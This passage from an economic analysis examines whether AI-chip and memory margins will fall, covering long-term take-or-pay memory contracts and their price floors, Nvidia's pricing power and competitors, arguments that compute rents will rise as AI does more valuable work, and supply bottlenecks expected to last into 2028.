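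ZDNet's *SK Hynix expects memory chip market to begin recovering in second half* (2023) describes chipmakers and their customers as holding more stock than they wanted during the 2023 memory slump, while prices fell sharply. Both sides then had a reason to wait, since customers could use the chips they already had and chipmakers still had unsold chips to clear.

It is hard to know how much buyers are over-ordering now, because they keep their real needs private. Burch (2026), in *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?*, tried to estimate this for OpenAI, which agreed in October 2025 to buy up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month from Samsung and SK hynix, or 10.8 million a year. OpenAI's planned 10-gigawatt Stargate data centres would hold about 3 million Nvidia circuit boards, each using about half a wafer's worth of memory. Burch estimates that the data centres would need about 3 million wafers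 in total, less than 30% of a year's purchases.

The arithmetic is wrong, since three million boards at half a wafer each come to 1.5 million wafers, not 3 million, but correcting this would only make the excess larger. Timing is a more serious problem. A South Korean presidential adviser said that OpenAI wanted the 900,000 wafers in 2029, and in February 2026 Samsung and SK hynix could together make only about 1.3 million a month. OpenAI is receiving far fewer today, and by 2029 it may want far more computing than Stargate would provide. Burch also speculates that OpenAI might be hoarding memory so that phones and laptops can't run AI by themselves, but ordinary caution about future supply would explain the same purchases.

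Even so, the example shows how exposed memory makers are to one customer's plans. If Samsung and SK hynix built enough capacity to supply all 900,000 wafers a month and OpenAI took only a third, the 600,000 left over would equal almost half of the two companies' monthly capacity in early 2026.

### Old chips as competition for new ones

Nvidia's customers can also choose not to buy, because the chips they already own still work. Litowitz and colleagues apply the economist Ronald Coase's 1972 argument that a monopolist selling durable goods competes with the goods it has already sold and those it will sell later.

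Suppose one group of buyers values a chip at *y* and another values it at a lower price, *x*. The seller would like to charge the first group *y* and then cut the price to *x* for the second. But the first group can see the price cut coming. A buyer who pays a price *p* today gains *y* − *p*. One who waits gains *y* − *x*, but later, so that gain counts for less. If *d* is the value today of a dollar's worth of benefit next period, waiting is worth *d*(*y* − *x*). The most the seller can charge today is the price at which buyers are indifferent between the two:

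*p* = *dx* + (1 − *d*)*y*

Suppose a chip is worth $40,000 to the first group and $25,000 to the second. The seller can charge only $26,500 if buyers are patient and *d* is 0.9, but $35,500 if they are in a hurry and *d* is 0.3. Coase concluded that with many groups of buyers, all almost perfectly patient, the price would fall all the way to the competitive level, even with a single seller.

Litowitz and colleagues think AI-chip buyers are currently in the second situation. Nvidia releases a new generation about every two years, each with roughly five times the throughput of the last, which gives buyers a reason to wait. But a customer whose chip would earn back its price in a year loses more than that price by waiting eighteen months. Litowitz and colleagues expect that as supply catches up and more used chips come onto the market, the cost of waiting will fall and Nvidia's margin will fall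 with it, but they don't say when.

This is a plausible reason for margins to fall further once a shortage eases, but it can't explain much by itself. Nvidia's chips were durable before 2023 too, and it still earned a gross margin in the mid-60s percent range. The argument also depends on buyers expecting the price to drop, and Nvidia has been raising its server prices, so a buyer who waits now may pay more for the same machine.

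Competition from old chips also depends on how fast sales are growing. If sales double every year and chips last five years, the chips from the previous four years add up to slightly less than this year's sales. If sales are flat, the older chips outnumber this year's by four to one. Older chips do less work each, so these ratios overstate how much computing they supply. Competition from old chips is therefore weakest in a boom and grows when sales level off, which is also when new factories are most likely to add more capacity than buyers need.

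### How similar the earlier booms were

The strongest reason to doubt the comparison with the two slumps covered here is that AI chips have different buyers. Much of the fall in demand in those slumps came from consumers, who bought fewer PCs, phones and graphics cards, and from cryptocurrency miners, who no longer needed the hardware. AI chips go mostly to data centres. In the quarter to July 2022, Nvidia's gaming revenue fell by 44%, while its data-centre revenue rose by 1%, to 61% above its level a year earlier.

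Data-centre customers can cut their spending too. Nvidia's sales to them fell by 14% in the quarter to January 2019, which it attributed to a broad slowdown across its customers. Demand in the DRAM boom of 2017–18 also came from data centres as well as gadgets. SK hynix described server demand as strong at the peak, and Micron had set revenue records in all its major markets, including cloud data centres.

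In September 2018, Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, spoke of "secular and diversified growth drivers in our industry", meaning growth that would outlast the usual cycle. The company's gross margin more than halved over the next fifteen months. But sellers are sometimes right. In August 2022, just after Nvidia's worst quarter of that period, Kress said the company believed its long-term gross margin was intact, and within fifteen months it was higher than at any point in either cryptocurrency boom. What sellers say about their future margins seems to be poor evidence either way.

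The table's six rows also amount to fewer than six independent cases. They cover three companies in two downturns, and some of the same slumps in consumer spending hurt both Nvidia and the memory makers. If a DRAM boom had an even chance of ending in a collapse, two collapses in a row would still happen a quarter of the time. The physical reasons for expecting a cycle, such as slow construction and plants that keep running at a loss, are stronger evidence than the number of past cases.

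Those cases are also hard to use for predicting when prices will fall, because the 12 to 18 months in the memory rows are counted from a peak that was only obvious afterwards. The Register's *The end (of the flash boom) is nigh!* (2018) reported SK hynix's record quarter alongside warnings from analysts that the industry might not need its new factories. The analysts were right, and that October was almost exactly the peak. But the company's operating margin had already been 46% a year earlier. A customer who decided then that such profits couldn't last, and put off buying memory until they were gone, would have waited 27 months.

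## The case that contracts and market power will keep margins high

In the memory slumps that followed the 2018 and 2021 peaks, customers could stop ordering. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said in August 2026 that the industry's old "long-term" agreements lasted only twelve months and weren't binding (박, 2026, *마이크론 회장이 밝힌 '메모리 장기공급계약'의 비밀*). Memory makers' contracts now usually last five years, and Micron's customers must pay even if they don't take the chips.

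These contracts are the main evidence that this boom has changed the market, so margins may not return to their old levels even if supply becomes ample. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, argues that memory is changing, at least for now, from a boom-and-bust business to one limited by supply and governed by contracts. For AI chips, the argument is mostly about Nvidia's market power.

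### What the new memory contracts contain

A long-term agreement is a multi-year supply contract that fixes volumes and often limits the price. Micron has disclosed the most about its terms. *MU Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026) describes 16 agreements, most of which run to the end of 2030. Customers commit to buy a set volume each year on "take-or-pay" terms, so they owe the money whether or not they collect the chips. The largest agreements also have a price floor, and a price ceiling set at the market price in the second quarter of 2026. Micron (2026) told analysts that the two sides negotiate the price within those limits every quarter, and that no clause lets a customer cancel.

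Customers also pay Micron cash deposits, which it can spend but must return, mostly in the second half of the contract. By the end of September 2026, Micron had signed 26 agreements backed by $32 billion of deposits and other guarantees, according to *美光电话会* (鲍, 2026).

The other two large makers have similar arrangements. SK hynix has agreements with 14 large customers that cover more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028, according to *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청* (권, 2026). Samsung and its customers extend their contracts by a year every year, so that about five years always remain, according to *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법* (박, 2026).

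| Maker | Coverage | Price terms | Security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Samsung | Plan for 60–70% of DRAM and NAND capacity | Floor on standard products | Advance payments |
| SK hynix | More than 50% of 2027 and 2028 capacity | Market price within an agreed range | Deposits |
| Micron | About 20% of DRAM and a third of NAND volume (June 2026) | Floor and ceiling in the largest agreements | Deposits and letters of credit |

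Samsung may already have reached its target. In July it had five-year agreements with five data-centre customers and was close to signing five more, according to *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028* (Wang, 2026). By October it reportedly had contracts for 70% of its general-purpose DRAM and all of its HBM (Shaik, 2026, *Samsung secures its profits for the next 5 years amid AI boom*). *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026) also gives 70% as the upper figure for the industry.

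A contract can commit a customer to buying 70% of a factory's output and still leave the price to the market. A few of Micron's agreements have no price limits. 张 reports in *报道：SK海力士与客户签订无价格上限的长期供应合约* that SK hynix's contracts have no price ceiling, although the company describes an agreed price range. Both accounts could be true if terms differ between customers.

Customers accept these terms because they are afraid of going without memory. Micron said many wanted to sign up for more than it could promise. The terms also protect customers with price ceilings, which exist partly because Micron's biggest customers pushed back on price, according to *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

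### What a price floor does when prices fall

Micron doesn't publish its floor prices. It says only that its gross margin at those prices would be well above the low-60s percent it earned in the best quarter of any past cycle. On the June earnings call, TD Cowen analyst Krish Sankar estimated that a margin of about 62% would mean a floor of roughly $700 for a 64-gigabyte server module that was then selling for $1,500. Micron did not confirm the figure.

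If a price of $700 gives a 62% margin, the module costs about $266 to make. The table shows what Micron's margin would be at different spot prices (prices for immediate purchase) if half its output were under contracts with a $700 floor and a $1,500 ceiling.

| Spot price | Contract price | Margin on spot sales | Margin on contract sales | Overall margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2,000 | $1,500 | 87% | 82% | 85% |
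| $1,500 | $1,500 | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| $750 | $750 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| $375 | $700 | 29% | 62% | 51% |
| $200 | $700 | −33% | 62% | 41% |

If the spot price halved from $1,500 to $750, it would still be above the $700 contract floor, so contract customers would get the whole reduction. The floor matters only if the price falls by more than 53%. If the price halved again, to $375, contract customers would still pay $700, nearly twice the spot price.

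So floors like these would let memory get much cheaper but prevent the kind of collapse that followed earlier booms. The real floor is probably higher than $700, because Micron said its margin at the floor price would be "well beyond" the old peak. If that margin were 70%, for example, the floor price would be about $890, and contract customers would save at most 41%.

The guaranteed amounts are also small compared with Micron's current sales. As of September, its agreements guaranteed about $150 billion in revenue, or roughly $35 billion a year if spread evenly to the end of 2030. Micron's revenue in its latest quarter was $54.2 billion, an annual rate of $217 billion, so the guaranteed revenue is only about 16% of current annual sales.

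But Micron's costs are also small compared with its sales. Micron (2026) reported direct costs and overheads of $8.1 billion in the quarter to May 2026, or about $33 billion a year. The minimum payments alone would cover those costs, even if Micron received nothing for the rest of its memory. New factories will raise its costs, so this won't stay true for long. Still, a return to the losses of 2023 looks much less likely if customers keep to their contracts.

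### Whether customers would pay in a glut

A customer has little reason to break a contract while the market price is above the floor, but the incentive grows as the price falls further below it. Micron's $32 billion of deposits and guarantees equals about 21% of the $150 billion minimum. If the market price fell more than 21% below the floor, the average customer would save money by giving up its deposit and buying elsewhere, as long as it owed nothing more. With a floor of $700, the break-even price would be about $550.

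Micron says it can deduct unpaid amounts from the customer's deposit, and that the customer remains liable for the rest. In a deep glut, the floor would therefore depend on whether Micron was willing to sue its largest customers and whether they could pay.

Solar panel makers were in a similar position in the 2000s, when polysilicon (the refined silicon used in solar cells) was scarce and they signed long take-or-pay contracts for it. Prices later collapsed, and a subsidiary of the German company SolarWorld stopped buying from its American supplier, Hemlock, at the contract price. A US court awarded Hemlock about $793 million in 2016, and an appeals court upheld the award in August 2017. By then, SolarWorld had filed for insolvency, and its subsidiary could not afford to pay.

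In the same period, AMD had a take-or-pay agreement with its manufacturer, GlobalFoundries, but needed fewer wafers than it had promised to buy. The two companies renegotiated in 2012, and AMD paid $320 million to reduce its commitment. This case and the previous one show two ways a seller can end up with less than the buyer promised, though two cases can't show how often such contracts fail.

Today's largest memory customers are much richer than SolarWorld was. Industry observers think Samsung's first five are Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle, and that the next group may include OpenAI and Anthropic. The big cloud companies could probably afford to overpay for memory for several years. An AI developer that relies on outside investors might not be able to, especially since a collapse in AI spending could both create a glut of memory and cut off its funding.

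Even a rich customer could bargain for a lower price floor today by offering to extend its contract to 2033, and a memory maker with idle machines might accept. Micron's contracts also provide for price premiums on later generations of memory, such as DDR6, but leave the amounts to future negotiations. By 2029, a large part of what customers buy may be products whose prices nobody has agreed on yet. Negotiating these prices later would help Micron get around its price ceilings in a shortage, but would help customers in a glut.

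The contracts reduce one cause of past gluts, which is customers placing duplicate orders that they can later cancel. Duplicates are expensive when a customer has to leave a deposit and pay for everything it orders. SK hynix argues that it is building for confirmed demand and so runs little risk of oversupply, according to 박 and 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "10여개 고객과 5년 LTA"⋯AI 메모리 공급부족 장기화 전망[컨콜종합]*. But a signed contract confirms only that a customer expects to need the memory. If the cloud companies are all too optimistic about AI, they will have contracted for more memory than they need.

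### Why three memory makers might hold back

Even without contracts or a secret agreement, memory makers could keep margins up by building less than the market would take. In the earlier example, the price is 240 − *Q* and a chip costs 40 to make. With many small makers, capacity would grow to 200 and the price would fall to 40. Suppose instead that there are three equal makers, and each chooses the capacity that earns it the most, given what the other two build.

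Each maker then stops at 50 chips, for a total of 150 and a price of 90. If one maker produced one more chip, the price of all its chips would fall to 89. Its revenue would rise from 50 × 90 = 4,500 to 51 × 89 = 4,539, and that gain of 39 is less than the chip's cost of 40. The margin over long-run cost therefore stays at 56%, even though each maker is free to expand. Economists call this Cournot competition. It becomes less profitable as more firms join, and a fourth equal maker, perhaps a Chinese one, would lower the price to 80.

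Long-term agreements can weaken this kind of restraint. Suppose each maker has already sold 25 of its 50 chips at a price that no longer moves with the market because it has hit the contract's floor or ceiling. An extra chip now lowers the price of only the other 25. Revenue from chips sold at the market price rises from 25 × 90 = 2,250 to 26 × 89 = 2,314, a gain of 64, so the extra chip is worth building. If all three makers reason this way, the market price settles at about 71 instead of 90. The economists Blaise Allaz and Jean-Luc Vila described this effect of advance sales in 1993. Contracts that protect a memory maker's margin on some of its output may therefore encourage it to overbuild for buyers without such contracts.

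The makers also have a poor record of restraining output. The same three companies dominated DRAM before each of the last two slumps, and in the second they cut production only after prices had fallen a long way. The model assumes they know future demand, whereas real makers have to guess it years ahead.

It is hard to tell whether memory makers are limiting supply now or can't build any faster. They have the money to build more. Micron spent $7.1 billion on plants and equipment in the quarter to May 2026, after government grants, which was 28% of the cash from its operations. A year earlier it spent $2.7 billion, or 58%. Nam reports that SK hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026. The companies might be doing this to limit supply, or because they have already ordered every machine they can install.

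Micron is increasing its investment, although it said in June that it would "remain disciplined." It raised its spending plan for the financial year from $25 billion to $27 billion, and expects to spend about $25 billion in the first half of the next one. Most of the increase will go on buildings. This suggests that a lack of factory space, which takes years to add, is limiting supply.

Idle machines or growing stocks of unsold chips would be better evidence of restraint. Neither is visible at Micron. Its inventory was $8.6 billion in May 2026, almost the same as nine months earlier, and it said its DRAM stocks were very low. For now, at least for Micron, being unable to build more seems a better explanation than restraint.

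It will be clearer whether Micron is holding back supply once its new buildings are ready. The company expects its first new Idaho factory to produce its first wafers in mid-2027, and says it will adjust its supply plans to market conditions. If it installs equipment as fast as suppliers can deliver it, even as prices weaken, it was not holding back. If the buildings stand half empty while memory still sells for several times its cost, deliberately limiting supply would be the more plausible explanation.

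### Where Nvidia's pricing power comes from

Nvidia's margin depends on how hard its chips are to replace, and one obstacle is software. Developers have written programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, since the late 2000s. A company that switches to a different chip has to adapt and retest its programs and retrain its engineers. AI coding tools can now do much of this work, so Nvidia's advantage may be weakening.

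Networking also ties customers to Nvidia. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, and Nvidia sells the links and switches that connect them. A rival therefore needs a complete system that works as well as Nvidia's, not just a fast chip. Nvidia also updates its data-centre products every year, so a rival that takes three years to match today's chip will have to compete with a newer one.

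Finally, Nvidia reserves supplies far in advance. In June 2026 it signed a multi-year agreement with SK hynix to develop and supply memory (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia and SK hynix ink multi-year memory co-development and supply agreement*). Its total supply commitments have reportedly reached $390 billion. Nvidia's direct costs were about $29 billion in the quarter to October 2026, so that sum would cover more than three years of production at the current rate, but less if sales grow as planned. In November, Nvidia raised its forecast for revenue growth in the year to January 2028 from 70% to 75% (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*).

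During a shortage, these commitments keep parts away from rivals. Nvidia also seems to pay less for memory than AMD does. At the HBM4 prices Cantor heard, the 288 gigabytes for one chip would cost Nvidia about $9,200 and AMD about $11,500.

The same commitments would hurt Nvidia in a glut, because it would have to keep paying for parts it had ordered at high prices while customers expected discounts. Much smaller commitments contributed to its inventory charges in 2022. Unlike software or networking, these commitments protect Nvidia's margin only while other companies want the same supplies.

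### Why competition hasn't lowered Nvidia's margin

Nvidia's rivals are already large. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips supplied a little over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, with Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips making up much of the rest. Broadcom helps Google design its TPUs and also works on custom chips for other companies. AMD sells GPUs that compete directly with Nvidia's.

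These alternatives can be cheaper. When Amazon released Trainium2 in December 2024, it advertised 30% to 40% better performance for the price than the GPU-based servers it was then renting out. This is a seller's claim about an old product, but the savings are plausible because a company that designs its own chips doesn't pay Nvidia's margin. It may still pay the margin of a supplier such as Broadcom, whose adjusted gross margin was about 78% in late 2025. That figure includes a very profitable software business, though, and Broadcom warned that growing AI chip sales would lower it.

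AMD reported a gross margin of 52% for the quarter to September 2025, when Nvidia's was about 73%. At those margins, AMD charges 2.1 times its direct costs and Nvidia 3.8 times, so a chip that cost both companies the same to make would be about 45% cheaper from AMD. (The comparison is rough, since AMD also sells processors for PCs and game consoles.)

A 45% discount on a chip cuts the total cost of owning and running it by less than 45%, because the buyer also pays for the building, power and other equipment it needs. Suppose an Nvidia chip costs $40,000, a rival costs $22,000, and each needs another $20,000 of support over its life. The totals are $60,000 and $42,000, so the rival has to do more than 70% as much work to be the better buy. If the customer is short of electricity, the rival has to do better still, because each weaker chip uses power that could have run a stronger one.

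This explains how Nvidia can charge far more than its rivals and still find customers, but not why its margin has hardly changed as those rivals have grown. The shortage is probably a large part of the reason. TPUs, Trainium chips and AMD's GPUs all need HBM from the same three memory makers, and most need TSMC's advanced packaging. When Google makes more TPUs, it uses parts that might otherwise have gone into Nvidia's chips. So rivals can gain market share without creating a surplus, and Nvidia can still sell everything it makes.

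Nvidia's steady margin since 2023 is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if chips were plentiful. Its margin of around 65% before the boom is better evidence of lasting pricing power, although Nvidia faced less competition from custom AI chips then.

Cloud companies can also use their own chips to bargain with Nvidia. If Google can move some of its work to its own TPUs, it can credibly threaten to buy fewer GPUs, and Nvidia might offer it a discount. The threat is limited today because other customers are waiting for the same GPUs. If supply were ample, Nvidia would have to cut its price or lose the sale. A university or small company that can't design its own chip can't make this threat, so it would benefit only if Nvidia lowered its prices for everyone or a rival sold a good enough alternative.

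## The case that compute will get dearer as AI does more valuable work

Contracts and market power could stop margins from falling. Another argument is that compute will get more expensive, because a chip is worth more to its user when AI models do more valuable work. On this view, the price depends mainly on how good the models are, so rental prices could fall if AI stopped improving, even while Nvidia had no serious rival. If AI keeps improving, they could rise even for old chips that many competing cloud companies own.

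Rents for old chips have risen. The one-year contract rent for an H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, rose 40% between October 2025 and spring 2026, according to Nishball and colleagues. Nvidia's market power can't easily explain the rise, since Nvidia sold those chips long ago. But an ordinary shortage could, so the rise doesn't prove that rents went up because AI is doing more valuable work.

### Revenue that grows faster than compute

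Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on technology, made the argument in a blog post in mid-2026. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year, while the leading AI labs' compute has grown about threefold. If both trends continue, each unit of compute has to bring in 3.3 times as much revenue after a year. A lab's revenue from its models can be written as

revenue = *C* × *s* × *p* / (1 − *m*)

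where *C* is the amount of compute, *s* is the share used for inference (running models for customers), *p* is the price the lab pays per unit of compute, and *m* is its gross margin on inference. If *C* only triples, the other terms have to make up the difference. The table starts from a margin of 80% and an inference share of 50%, close to Patel's guesses for 2026.

| What changes | What it would take |
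| --- | --- |
| Margin only | A rise from 80% to 94% |
| Inference share only | A rise from 50% to 167%, which is impossible |
| Price of compute only | A 3.3-fold rise |
| All three | A margin of 85%, a share of 60% and a 2.1-fold rise in price |

Patel doubts that AI labs' margins can reach the mid-90s in percent, because customers would switch to the next-best model. Labs also don't want to use much more of their compute for inference, since they need it to train better models. If neither can rise much, the price of compute would have to rise as AI does more valuable work.

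The result depends a lot on the starting margin. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, put Anthropic's gross margin at only about 44% in the second quarter of 2026. From there, a rise to 83% could be enough on its own. PitchBook's figure covers the whole company, while Patel's is for inference on one new model, so both could be right.

The assumption about revenue is shakier. Tenfold growth would take Anthropic to about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and Patel himself says the trend may not last. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing shows revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 12 times the figure a year earlier. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Growth of 47% a quarter is about 4.6-fold a year. If revenue grew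 at that rate and compute tripled, a rise in the inference margin from 80% to 87% would be enough to cover the difference, with no increase in the price of compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks growth is probably picking up again in the fourth quarter.

Even if this argument is right about the rent on a data centre, the cost of a calculation could change little, because new chips do several times as much work per watt as older ones. In *Dylan Patel*, an August 2026 interview with the founder of SemiAnalysis, Dwarkesh Patel describes the labs' compute as tripling in gigawatts, a measure that leaves out this gain in efficiency. If a gigawatt cost 3.3 times as much but did three times as many calculations, each calculation would cost only about 10% more.

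### What a chip's work is worth

Demand for AI chips is what economists call derived demand, because it comes from what the chips help to produce. A bakery buys an oven to make bread it can sell, and an AI lab buys chips to sell their output or use it to build better models. Neither will pay more than the extra output is worth.

Patel estimates that if an AI system running on a single H100 could do the work of a human software engineer, the chip would be worth more than $250,000 a year at market pay for engineers. That was 15 times the spot rent when he wrote. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, $250,000 is about $28.50 an hour, so his multiple implies a rent of about $1.90 an hour. At a rent of $3 an hour, the multiple would fall to 9.5.

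The estimate may be too low, because an engineer works perhaps 2,000 hours a year and a chip can run for all 8,760. It also assumes that one chip is enough to run an AI that does one engineer's work, which nobody can know before such a system exists.

A more serious objection, from a reader of Patel's post, is that a chip's rent can differ from the value of its work. Suppose there are 100 chips. Engineering work worth $28.50 an hour per chip could use 60 of them, office work worth $8 could also use 60, and making short videos worth $2 could use any number. Engineering gets its 60 chips and office work gets the other 40. All 100 rent for $8, because that is the most the last user to get a chip will pay. With 130 chips, 10 would make videos and the rent would be $2.

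Now suppose that better models create enough engineering work for 110 chips. The rent rises from $8 to $28.50, although the number of chips hasn't changed. Patel expects this outcome, but it requires valuable work to grow faster than the supply of chips. If supply grows faster, the rent falls towards the cost of providing a chip, however valuable the chip's best use is. So the high price is still a scarcity premium, which better AI makes larger.

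### Whether more AI workers would be worth less each

Millions of AI engineers would probably push down the price of engineering. Patel replies that this may rest on the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work. Economists generally find that skilled immigration doesn't lower wages in the long run, because newcomers allow more specialisation and come up with new ideas.

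Patel's readers pointed out two differences between immigration and AI. Immigrants spend their wages, which creates work for others, whereas AI systems don't. Immigration is also slow enough for other workers to change jobs, while a company can copy an AI worker as fast as it can find chips. Patel accepts that the change may be too large and too fast for the usual result to hold.

Other kinds of work may also hold AI back. One reader gave the example of drug development, where AI can design drugs faster but people still have to test them on patients. The same reader thought the $250,000 might fall to $50,000 once AI did most of the coding. That would still be $5.70 an hour, three times the rent implied by Patel's multiple. Rents could therefore still rise if the value of AI labour fell a lot, but not fifteenfold.

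### Efficiency and cheap models

Better software lets a lab do the same work with fewer chips. Trask, in *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved*, argues that most current demand for AI chips is waste, and puts the possible savings at a factor of between 140,000 and several billion. Trask gets part of this range by comparing an AI model to a library and counting books and pages, and admits that the estimates are crude. The numbers aren't worth much, but Trask is right that demand for chips could drop long before chipmakers could cancel a factory, because a lab can install better software the day after someone invents it.

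However, efficiency doesn't necessarily lower rents. Suppose new software lets a chip do twice as much work. If the price of that work falls by 30%, the chip earns 40% more per hour (2 × 0.7 = 1.4). If the price falls by 60%, it earns 20% less (2 × 0.4 = 0.8). The result depends on how much more AI work customers buy when it gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in pre-training, the first stage of building a model, shrinks about threefold a year, and argues that spending will rise anyway.

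So far that seems right. *SemiAnalysis创始人*, by 龙, reports that Dylan Patel's team found the cost of running AI at a given quality falls about 60-fold a year, yet chip rents rose in 2026. Patel expects the shortage to last because new models add useful tasks faster than the industry adds compute.

But the same 60-fold fall undermines Dwarkesh Patel's prediction that expensive compute will price out cheap uses such as AI-generated short videos. Even if compute became ten times as expensive in a year, output of today's quality would cost a sixth of what it does now. Such uses might get a smaller share of the chips, but they probably wouldn't get more expensive.

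Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also put pressure on prices. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, costs $0.95 per million input tokens (pieces of text), compared with $5 for Anthropic's Opus. Nishball and colleagues think this has very little effect on Opus prices, because open models are still noticeably worse at real office work. Venture investors at Wing take a similar view. Their *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* cites a survey by Menlo, another investment firm, in which 66% of companies' AI workloads moved to the newest model within months and only 11% switched supplier to save money. By contrast, Battelle Media's *The Economics of AI Are Shifting* (2026) cites news that Microsoft has replaced OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with cheaper ones of its own in some apps.

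Customers' choice of model matters less for the price of compute, though, because open models need chips too. Dylan Patel says almost anyone can rent a rack of GB300 chips, download Kimi and earn more than the rent. Cheap open models limit what the labs can charge, but the companies running them also bid for chips. These models would lower chip rents only if they used much less compute per finished task and customers didn't respond by buying more.

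### The bet on metals

Patel worries that he is repeating the biologist Paul Ehrlich's mistake. In 1980 Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that the prices of five metals would rise over the next decade as the world's population grew. The prices fell, because high prices had given people a reason to find more metal and use less of it.

Patel thinks compute is different because its supply responds more slowly and it has fewer substitutes. Making more chips depends on specialised machines that will be scarce until at least 2030. He also notes that Ehrlich would have won in some other decades. These points aren't a complete answer, since new mines also take years to open. A better defence is that his claim is about the next few years. He expects compute to become cheap eventually, once robots can turn raw materials into computers.

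### Why costly chips favour efficient models

Patel expects expensive compute to help the labs with the best models, and calls this the Alchian–Allen effect. Adding the same fixed cost to a good product and an ordinary one makes the good one relatively cheaper. Suppose one lab charges $1 for a task and a better lab charges $3, and the customer also pays to rent a chip for an hour in each case. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, the totals are $3 and $5, so the better model costs 67% more. If it rents for $20, the totals are $21 and $23, so the better model costs about 10% more.

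Patel adds that a weaker model needs more chip time to get the same result. If it needs three hours and the better model needs one, the better model saves $4 when chips rent for $2 an hour and $40 when they rent for $20. The lab with the better model could raise its price by up to that amount. Strictly speaking, this isn't the Alchian–Allen effect, because the added cost differs between the two models, but it is probably more important than that effect.

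The most advanced models may not be the ones that would benefit. Some of Patel's readers argued that ten copies of a small open model may be a better use of chips than one copy of a leading model. Another replied that a weaker model fails some tasks even in a thousand attempts. If both are right, small models would gain on routine work and the best models on hard problems.

### Who gets the money

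Chip designers and their suppliers took most of the profit from AI between 2023 and 2025, while the labs lost money. But Nishball and colleagues estimate that in 2026 Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from 38% to more than 70% in a few months, while Nvidia and TSMC barely raised their prices.

Dylan Patel gives figures per megawatt of capacity, apparently for a year of use.

| Measure | Million dollars per megawatt |
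| --- | --- |
| Usual price of compute | 10–15 |
| Price SpaceX charged Anthropic and Google | 25–40 |
| Anthropic's revenue from inference | up to 50 |

Before its other costs, Anthropic would keep at least $35 million of the $50 million at the usual price, but $10 million to $25 million at SpaceX's prices. SpaceX could charge so much because it had built data centres without finding a customer first, so it had finished capacity to sell when the labs were desperate. Google reportedly pays it $900 million a month for 110,000 chips, or about $11 per chip-hour, roughly twice the spot rent at the time. Even so, Dylan Patel thinks the labs' customers gain more from AI than the labs or their suppliers do.

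Anthropic is paying more for some of its compute because it bought late. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on short-term compute, which its filing says "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. Sacra, a research firm, calculates that the ratio of revenue to compute and infrastructure expense fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third. Those ratios imply that the expense rose from about $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion, an increase equal to about 80% of the extra revenue. Some of the increase came from buying more compute rather than paying higher prices, and the filing doesn't separate the two.

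These ratios are much lower than the table suggests because the labs use most of their compute for research and training. Dylan Patel estimates that inference usually takes 40% of a lab's compute, and thinks that share has begun to fall. Revenue is therefore a poor guide to what labs will pay for chips. A lab that expects a better model to earn far more later may pay more for compute than it can earn from customers today.

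Chipmakers could still claim more of the money. Nishball and colleagues estimated in May 2026 that a cloud company had to charge $4.92 an hour for a Vera Rubin chip to make its usual return. A lab training models could pay up to $12.25 an hour before an older GB300 became the better deal. Nvidia, the cloud company and the lab can bargain over the $7.33 in between. If GB300 rents rise, the $12.25 limit rises too.

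Dylan Patel expects suppliers to use this room to raise prices, memory makers quickly and TSMC slowly. Yet he expects most compute to sell for less than $20 billion per gigawatt at the end of 2027, up from between $10 billion and $15 billion, which would be at most a doubling. Most cloud companies can't do what SpaceX did, because lenders want a customer's commitment before they finance a data centre. The cloud company and its customer therefore agree on the price long before the chips are running, so a sudden rise in the value of AI work mostly benefits the lab that has already signed.

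## How soon supply can catch up with demand

More valuable AI work raises chip rents only if it grows faster than the chip supply. The three views therefore disagree first about how fast supply can grow. Little new factory capacity will open before mid-2027. The memory makers expect shortages until 2028 or even 2030, while several independent forecasters expect memory prices to level off or fall sooner.

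### The bottlenecks

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* names advanced logic wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the three main limits on AI chip production. All three have been scarce since 2023. Expanding their supply takes clean rooms (the dust-free halls where chipmakers work) and lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers. Running the finished chips also takes electricity.

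| Bottleneck | Lead time | Planned expansion | Likely relief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced logic wafers | Over five years for a new process | Four 3-nanometre factories in 2027–28 | 2028 or later |
| Packaging | Not disclosed | New TSMC plants in Taiwan and Arizona | No date given |
| HBM | Most 2027 output already sold | New memory factories from mid-2027 | 2028 at the earliest |
| Clean rooms | Almost five years for Micron's Idaho factory | Sites in the US and South Korea | From mid-2027 |
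| Lithography machines | Some customers want to order for 2030 | 30% more in 2027, perhaps 30% more in 2028 | After 2028 |
| Power | Nearly three years for large transformers | Turbine makers sold out through 2029 | Varies by site |

The relief dates are rough, because suppliers announce when factories open and not when shortages end.

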